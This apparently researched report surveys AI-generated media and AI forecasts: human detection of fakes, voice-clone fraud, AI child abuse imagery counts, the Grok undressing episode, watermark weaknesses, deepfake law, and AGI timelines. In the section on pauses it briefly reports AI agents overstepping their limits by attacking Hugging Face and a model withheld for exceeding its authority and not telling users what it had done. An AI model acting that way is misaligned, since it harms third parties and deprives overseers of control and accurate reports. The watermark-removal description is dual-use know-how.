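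The pair test is closer to a real fraud attempt, because a father who gets a call in his daughter's voice wonders what has happened to her and probably doesn't consider whether the voice is synthetic. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners spotted clones more reliably in longer ones, so a clone might be easier to spot in a longer phone call. But a poor phone line and a frightening story would make it harder to spot.

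### Recognising generated images and video

Results on how well people spot AI-generated pictures depend heavily on which pictures the researchers chose. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 difficult cases. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,000 images of mixed quality, to reflect what people usually come across. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used faces from GPT-4o and Imagen 3.

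In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed each participant 18 silent video clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) compares clips made in three ways.

| Study | Material | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | difficult images | 165 | 54% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | video | 87 | 60% |
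| Roca and colleagues | images of mixed quality, August 2024 | about 12,500 | 62% |
| Xue and colleagues | silent everyday video | 973 | 62.5% |
| Kim and Kim | portraits | 1,664 | 85.2% |

Faces are easier to judge than landscapes, as Roca and colleagues also found, but this doesn't explain the whole gap between 54% and 85%, because Pavão describes his images as relatively simple portraits too. He selected convincing ones, as a fraudster would, so his 54% is a better guide to deliberate deception. The 85% may be closer to what happens when people post the first picture a generator gives them.

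How easily people spot a generated clip also depends on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities*, people recognised as generated 79% of the clips that animated a still image but only 43% of those made from text alone. People also mistake real material for generated. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers were right in 60.3% of 48,114 judgements on generated clips, and called real footage generated in 22.8% of judgements. In Roca and colleagues' game, the image people most often misjudged was a genuine photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6% recognised as real.

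Some people are at much higher risk than average. Among Kim and Kim's participants who used phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among those who used computers, it fell by about nine points over the same age range.

People in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores well on average, but tended to think they were better than others. Those who were too sure of individual answers were more inclined to call clips human-made and more willing to share them. The study can't show that overconfidence causes sharing, but it suggests that warnings should address how sure people are as well as how well they can spot fakes. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised people's detection of AI images from 42% to 56%, but such lessons go out of date as generators lose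 their familiar flaws.

In all these tests except Barrington and colleagues' pair test, participants were told to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed gets no such instruction, so people are probably worse at spotting fakes in daily life.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on online crime in 2025. Americans filed 22,364 such complaints and reported losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion reported for all online crime, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million*. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AARP, an American organisation for older people, attributes $352 million of the AI-related losses to a group probably made up mostly of people aged 60 and over.

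This figure includes more than losses to cloned voices and faces. The FBI's examples also include fake social media profiles and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. A fake celebrity video may have attracted some of those victims, while others may only have exchanged messages with a chatbot. All other AI-related fraud, including calls from a supposed relative in distress, accounted for about $261 million.

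The FBI warns that its figure may be too low, because victims who didn't realise a voice was synthetic won't mention AI. The figure could also overstate AI's contribution, since many of these scams would have worked without it. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier, requires only a convincing email, and the FBI puts losses from it at $3 billion. To measure what cloning adds, investigators would have to record whether the victim heard or saw an imitation and whether it persuaded them to pay.

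In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video conference with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings.

### Sexual images of children and adults

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the most detailed figures on this material. The foundation is a British charity that finds such images and has them removed. In 2025 it confirmed 4,586 realistic AI-generated still images, about 1% of the criminal images it recorded. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI cases.

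The table combines these data with later figures. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14% from 2024, which implies about 7,000 stills that year. The half-year count comes from The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives the number of reports from British children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them.

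| Count | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | not given |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes | not given | 397 | 420 |

The number of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos found by analysts rose more than 260-fold in a year, while the number of still images apparently fell by a third. These counts depend on where analysts look, and one large collection can change them a great deal, so they are poor estimates of how much material exists. Even so, the appearance of thousands of videos is too large a change to dismiss. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

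The children's reports cover any suspected manipulation, so some of the images may not have come from AI, but the reports do show harm to identifiable children. Some offenders also generate new images of children who were abused in the past. The charity's analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they also found grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs. Such images make it harder for police to tell whether a child in a picture needs rescuing.

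From late December 2025, users of the social network X made sexualised images of women by replying to photographs of them and asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, and the group did not establish which were made without consent.

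X first restricted the feature to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and in January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened an investigation. Politicians were among the victims. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a UA.News article relaying a Politico report, mentions an image of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, and traces the EU's new ban to the outcry over Grok.

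A company can remove most of this capability from its own product within days, as X's changes suggest, but not from open-weight models people have already downloaded. Rules for large platforms will therefore probably reduce casual abuse by classmates and former partners more than abuse by determined offenders.

### Elections and persuasion

In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden won the primary easily, and regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the phone company $1 million.

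Studies of the elections that year found fewer such cases than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI-made falsehoods or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections, and found no evidence that they changed the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

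Those findings predate the video generators of late 2025, but better technology does not guarantee a larger effect. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Most voters had other sources of news, and her campaign denied the story at once. A fake released in the last hours of a close contest would be more dangerous and harder to study. A shift of 0.2 percentage points could decide a close election, but a survey with an error of one point can't detect it.

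Experiments suggest that video itself will have modest effects. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans the same political messages as either video or text. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw a video of it, but the video changed their attitudes only slightly more than text did. The strongest recent evidence of persuasion by AI concerns text. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models in writing, and the models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, some of them false. The study did not test how much a synthetic voice or face would add.

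Fakes can also help politicians deny genuine evidence. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found that politicians gained support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation when people had read about it, but mostly not when they had seen it on video. If people come to trust video less, these false claims may start to work against video too. Viewers already mistake a lot of real footage for generated video.

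### Emotional reliance on speaking systems

A voice might make people more attached to a chatbot than text does. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI tested this in 2025 by having 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, non-personal ones or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

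On average, people who used the chatbot by voice reported less loneliness and dependence than those who used it by text. This advantage shrank among the heaviest users, especially with the neutral voice. In every group, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

The researchers assigned the medium at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbot use is good or bad for people overall. It is evidence against the idea that voice is generally more addictive than text, at least over four weeks with the voices of that time. The small number of people who talk to a system for hours a day are the most worth studying, but a general trial includes few of them.

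### Signed metadata and watermarks

One way to label media is to attach a signed record, as the industry standard Content Credentials does. When a camera or generator creates a file, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It writes the hash into a record with the name of the tool and any edits, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to see whether the file has changed.

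The record is easy to lose, because screenshots don't include it and many platforms remove metadata when users upload a file. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a picture is real. A valid record can also mislead, because it proves only which device or company signed the file, not that the scene took place. For example, someone can use a camera that signs its files to photograph a generated picture on a screen. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign an image it had not taken.

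A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simple version, software raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by one level, out of 256, according to a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. The detector multiplies every pixel by the pattern and takes the average. In an unmarked picture, the bright and dark areas roughly cancel, leaving an average near zero with a typical error of

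s / √n,

where s is the spread of brightness values and n is the number of pixels. For a million pixels and a spread of 50 levels, the error is 0.05. The watermark moves the average to 1, which is 20 times the error and practically impossible by chance. If someone crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the error rises to 0.5, and the signal is only twice as large.

Google's SynthID and similar systems use neural networks to embed watermarks that survive cropping and compression better than simpler watermarks do. An attacker can still often remove the watermark, with little visible change, by adding noise to the picture and using a diffusion model to clean it up. People who run an open-weight generator may be able to switch the watermark off. Each company's detector tends to recognise only that company's watermark, and someone can make a genuine photograph look fake by copying a watermark onto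 it.

These labels work best for people who want to prove where their material came from. For example, a newspaper can sign all its photographs so that readers can check that a picture came from it. The labels are much weaker against a criminal, who can choose a generator that adds no mark.

### Why a good detector can still mislead

Detectors look for statistical traces of generation and need no cooperation from the maker. Roca and colleagues say Microsoft's own detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and generated images. Detectors often do worse in use. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes?* reports that they often fail on cropped or compressed images.

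Even at the laboratory rate, most alarms are false when fakes are rare, as with programs that listen for distressed callers. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

In a test where half the pictures are fake, the same detector's alarms would be right 95% of the time.

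Requiring a second detector to agree would make alarms much more reliable if it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's. About 90 fakes and 25 real pictures would set off both detectors, so 78% of the double alarms would be correct. In practice, both may misclassify the same unusual photographs. An alarm is a good reason to look for a picture's original source, but it isn't enough on its own to justify accusing a student or discrediting a witness.

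### The law in December 2026

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images, video or sound of identifiable people without their consent. UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous. Providers of general editing tools must filter content and block prohibited requests. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court.

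Enforcement has barely begun. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services. Pressing these companies may achieve more than pursuing each site, since a site removed from search results and app stores loses most of its new customers. In Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the law professor Philipp Hacker expects the ban to make such content harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards. Regulators will find it harder to act against sites hosted outside the EU.

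The AI Act also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated images, sound, video and text. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older systems had until 2 December. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is AI-generated, with lighter rules for art and satire. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

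The United States has narrower rules. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act targets publication, whereas the EU ban also covers the tools. The Federal Communications Commission has treated AI voices in automated calls as artificial voices since 2024, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them.

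No general US federal law requires AI companies to mark what their models generate. California passed a marking law that takes effect on 2 August 2026 for large providers and later for platforms and camera makers. Many states restrict election deepfakes, but the US Constitution protects much false political speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's election deepfake laws.

### Live voices and faces

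Most of the fakes in these studies and cases were prerecorded. A recording can't answer an unexpected question, so the person being targeted can ask something only the real person would know. A system that listens, reasons and speaks in a cloned voice can reply within a fraction of a second, apologise for a bad line or avoid the question. The Arup fraud apparently worked without live imitation, which suggests that it would mainly help criminals deceive more suspicious victims.

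AI agents that can talk on the phone would also make long scam calls cheap. Suppose a successful call brings in $5,000 and a human caller's time costs $5 per call. The fraud then needs one success in 1,000 calls to break even. If an agent can place the same call for 20 cents, it needs only one in 25,000. Ordinary families would then become targets, as small organisations do when cyberattacks get cheaper. Each caller could sound like someone the family knows.

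Labels and detectors are least useful against phone scams, because a call leaves no file to inspect before the victim has to decide. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection tools work on recordings. Checking every call live would require software to monitor private conversations. American phone networks already verify many callers' numbers, but not who is speaking.

Protection therefore has to rely less on how someone looks or sounds. A relative can hang up and call back on a number already saved in their phone, and a family can agree on a password. A company can require a second employee to approve any large transfer through a separate system, even if the chief financial officer appears to request it on a video call. A bank can delay the first payment to a new account by a day, which gives the customer time to contact the person who appeared to ask for the money.

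## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of very advanced AI range from 2027 to after 2050, mostly because they concern different achievements and assume different conditions. Expert panels have tended to underestimate benchmark progress, while the best-known fast scenario, AI 2027, overestimated how well agents would do ordinary work. Since METR's November report on Anthropic, several forecasters have moved their dates forward by years. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and so far companies have done so only for weeks at a time.

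### A different date for each definition

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though each forecaster defines it differently. The table's sources include a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and the forecasting site Metaculus. They also include a paper by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio with other researchers. The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

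| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Median or target | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | late 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | no major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts survey | late 2023 | machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | no major disruption to science |
| FRI experts | spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
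| Metaculus | July 2026 | one system passes a long Turing test and assembles a model car, among other tests | October 2032 | none |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | automated AI researcher | March 2028 | internal goal |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | September 2026 | AI completes research projects that take people months | mid-2028 | tentative extrapolation |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |

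The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job. The question's wording evidently affects the answer a great deal, so small differences between surveys mean little.

FRI's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and a date of 2050 if it did. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

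The Metaculus milestone requires physical skill as well as intellectual ability. A system could run an AI laboratory and still fail because it can't assemble a model car, so expecting automated research in 2027 is consistent with expecting the Metaculus milestone in 2032.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. FRI's milestone is similar, but most of FRI's experts expect it decades later.

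Company targets differ from forecasts because a company can set a goal it expects to miss. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI might completely fail to meet the March 2028 goal, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has since said it is making strong progress towards the goal.

Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that it is unlikely to come true and should have been precise enough to score.

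### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios as plausible, without giving dates or probabilities for each milestone.

| Scenario | Language and computer work in 2030 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | tasks that take people hours | made-up facts; people must supply context and check results |
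| Progress slows | well-defined tasks that take hours or days | people define the work and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | many professional tasks that take a month | weak continual learning; trouble in complex real-world settings |
| Progress accelerates | AI matches or surpasses people at intellectual work | most robots still lag people unless built for a particular role |

Hobbs and colleagues rate vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence separately from language, so a scenario can combine strong language skills with weak physical ones. One variant of slower progress includes simple robots, while one variant of continued progress is digital only. Even in the fastest scenario, robots handle complex work in many industries but don't generally match people. This separation fits the evidence from 2026, when models using code came close to adults on visual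 puzzles but robots had rarely been shown to work reliably in unfamiliar places.

The analysis uses information up to October 2025. At the lower end of its range, a stall at the level of late 2025 is no longer possible for software work because models have passed that level, though they could still stall at today's level. METR reports a time horizon of a week for GPT-6 Astra, which roughly matches the task length in the "slows" scenario for 2030. But that horizon is for 50% success, while the OECD illustrates its scenarios with 80% success, which models reach only on much shorter tasks.

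### What the sceptics argue

Yann LeCun, who formerly led Meta's AI research, says language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some two megabytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

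That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and the child has also learned by moving around and seeing what happens. LeCun proposes models that learn to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form, rather than word by word or pixel by pixel.

The slow progress of robots supports Yann LeCun's objection to learning from text alone, but his narrower claims have held up less well. In 2022 he said that no text would teach even a "GPT-5000" that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and GPT-4 got such questions right the next year. He has also argued that errors must compound in models that generate one token at a time, but reasoning models correct many of their own mistakes. Today's models also learn from images and from acting in software, so his objection applies to less of what they do.

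Gary Marcus complains that models are unreliable. An employer who can't tell which 5% of answers are wrong has to check all of them, so a model that is right 95% of the time may save little work. Higher average scores don't solve this if the errors remain unpredictable. OpenAI's figures partly support him, since the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time has hardly changed, even though they now succeed far more often on long tasks. But his argument doesn't explain why progress would stop, and programmers use unreliable agents productively because tests catch many of the errors.

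Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Agents couldn't learn continually from experience and were poor at using computers, and he thought fixing such problems would take years. He had learned from self-driving cars that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which is still below the 90% needed for the first nine.

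In December 2025, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that programming was changing dramatically and that programmers now wrote little of the code themselves, according to Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C.*. This suggests that agents became useful sooner than he had expected two months earlier. It is still consistent with his estimate of a decade, since coding could change quickly while other work did not.

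### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts in response to recent news. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, had AI passing the human level in mid-2027. In January 2026, HotNews.ro reported that the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, around 2034. By spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

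In August the AI Futures Project published a simple model of when this would happen. Let U be how many times as fast AI makes software engineers. If U − 1 doubles every T months, the time until U reaches a target U* is

T · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. This gives 5 · log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in an experiment, the same formula would give 33 months, or May 2029. METR thinks its range was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The forecast date is therefore sensitive to the present speed-up, which nobody knows well.

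METR's November report then surprised the group. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of that much speedup from AI by November below 4%. Lifland moved his median forecast for fully automated research from about 2030 to 2027.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of estimating the date.

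| Method | Date for automated research |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's index of automated work | late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending productivity gains reported by staff | mid-2028 |

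These results mostly rely on data from one company, including staff estimates that METR considers weak, so they are not fully independent. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3. With the same 80% share, AI would then have raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. At the low end of METR's range, therefore, the results would not be surprising enough to justify moving the date by three years.

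### Other reactions to METR's report

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the finding could imply a very early date. She estimates that doubling the overall pace requires finding better algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computation for experiments, so if labour and computation matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that factor, or four to nine times once she allows for uncertainty. She raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as research goes faster. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

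The important assumption is that progress will compound. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two questions that people often merge: how soon AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating without more computation. He updated strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards continued acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop of AI improving AI does not yet sustain itself, which is a reason for caution about continued acceleration.

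Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if it had not nearly arrived by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress.

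The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, progress should slow when spending does.

### AI 2027 against events

*Introducing AI 2027* (2025) describes a scenario in which agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, leading to superintelligence by early 2028. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, even if the detail made this exact course of events unlikely. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when he began writing.

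The first predictions in the AI 2027 scenario did well. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events were about a month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025, though those predictions were also the easiest. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures used. The group admitted that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, that one survey showed no rise in public concern about AI, and that the leading companies' security was worse than predicted. It also admitted that AI had helped software research much less than the scenario assumed.

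Three months later, METR's report reversed that last judgement. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in one quarter partly reflects news about Anthropic, but it also shows how hard the acceleration is to measure.

AI 2027 did worst at forecasting the length of real tasks that agents could do. It predicted that by late 2026 they would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times too long for actual research work at OpenAI at an 80% success rate. Newcomers may take ten times as long as experts to do the same work, but even allowing for that, the forecast is at least ten times too long. AI 2027 predicted benchmark results much better than performance on ordinary work, and its central claims about 2027 are still unresolved.

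### Expert panels, Metaculus and other forecasters

Expert panels, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that FRI ran in 2022, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in such contests, gave 2.3%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. FRI has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel still substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to give the panel's date of 2050 less weight, though it doesn't prove that the date is too late, because AI can do well on benchmarks long before it outperforms most professionals.

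Metaculus has a stranger record. At the end of 2024 its median for the first general AI was about 2031, roughly six years away. In July 2026 it was October 2032, still about six years away, although models had passed one benchmark after another in the meantime. A forecaster who always gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the coming year, whatever happens, produces this pattern. If that chance is λ, the median wait is about

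ln 2 / λ,

so a wait of 6.2 years corresponds to about 11% a year. It is as if 19 months of news had changed nothing. Forecasters may have been right to hold firm, since better scores in mathematics say little about assembling a model car. But anyone who used the later date as evidence that language models had slowed down would have been badly misled.

People who follow the benchmarks closely have erred in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported an underestimate. Time horizons on easily checked programming tasks had been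 expected to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but turned out to be about 20 times as long. On typical tasks inside AI companies, time horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) avoided such errors by giving a very wide range. He wrote in March 2025 that he would not be surprised if models surpassed experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. No event since has contradicted him, but a range that wide is little help to someone choosing a career or planning a power station. His more useful advice is that sceptics should name in advance a specific thing that language models will never do, and change their minds if a model does it.

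### The Bear Case claim by claim

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), an essay from March 2025, comes close to following that advice. It argues that language models will become useful tools but won't lead to AGI.

| Claim | Events by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | METR's time horizon rose from a little over two hours for GPT-5, by its original estimate, to a reported week for GPT-6 Astra | wrong |
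| RL won't help much where answers are hard to check | models still do badly on METR's tests of judgement | mostly right so far |
| Agents break down on complex software | agents complete 46% of OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | too pessimistic |
| AI will probably beat the FrontierMath test by the end of 2025 | the best models still failed most of its problems | too optimistic |
| Much longer reasoning won't solve mathematics | models have proved major open results | doubtful |
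| AI will raise productivity mainly as a tool | Anthropic's staff report mostly assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions | right so far |
| Other views will lose support by the end of 2025 | better coding agents won over some doubters that winter | wrong |

In the first claim, Ruthenis assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would come from enormous increases in pretraining. Those models also improved through RL and better harnesses, so the narrower claim that pretraining alone brings poor returns remains untested. Ruthenis also expected RL to produce reliable tools only for fixed kinds of task, but models have since become useful across a much wider range of software work.

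Mathematics matters most because Ruthenis wrote that solving it might invalidate his other predictions. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic later cut it to 76,000. If the proof stands, it far exceeds what Ruthenis expected of language models. But one proof, produced with a human mathematician, doesn't show that AI has solved mathematics in general. And because results are easiest to check in mathematics, the proof doesn't refute his claim about other fields.

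The essay was therefore wrong about how far language models would go in fields with checkable answers, but much more accurate about other fields. AI 2027 has roughly the opposite record, with better predictions for fields with checkable answers than for the rest.

### Pauses and what they do to forecasts

The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. That was a reasonable simplification until summer 2026. In August OpenAI paused some RL training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September it paused training of its most capable models. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

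OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on 17 November. OpenAI reports that on Agents' Last Exam the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. Both GPT-6.2 models reached the company's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The delay may have improved the model's behavior, and there is no sign that it made the model less capable.

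These pauses caused delays of weeks, while the AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates by years in a single month. A three-month pause at every company would move a forecast from September to December 2027. Shelving a release has even less effect on research, because the company can keep using the model internally. A slowdown would have to cover several companies and last much longer to change the forecasts substantially.

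Amodei called for such a slowdown across the industry on 12 September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. METR was examining Anthropic's records at the time and found that its pace had doubled, ETV Bharat reports. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so public support for a slowdown doesn't show that any company will slow down first.

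Companies have since discussed how to monitor a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei published proposals for legislation and that OpenAI agreed to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI also suggested tracking the perplexity of base models, a measure of how badly they predict text. Perplexity is easy to compare over time if everyone uses the same test text, but it would miss gains from RL, tools and longer reasoning, which have driven much of the recent progress. A company could therefore meet a perplexity limit while its agents kept improving quickly.

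Readers can adjust a conditional forecast themselves. Suppose automated research has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it that year. The overall chance is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 35%.

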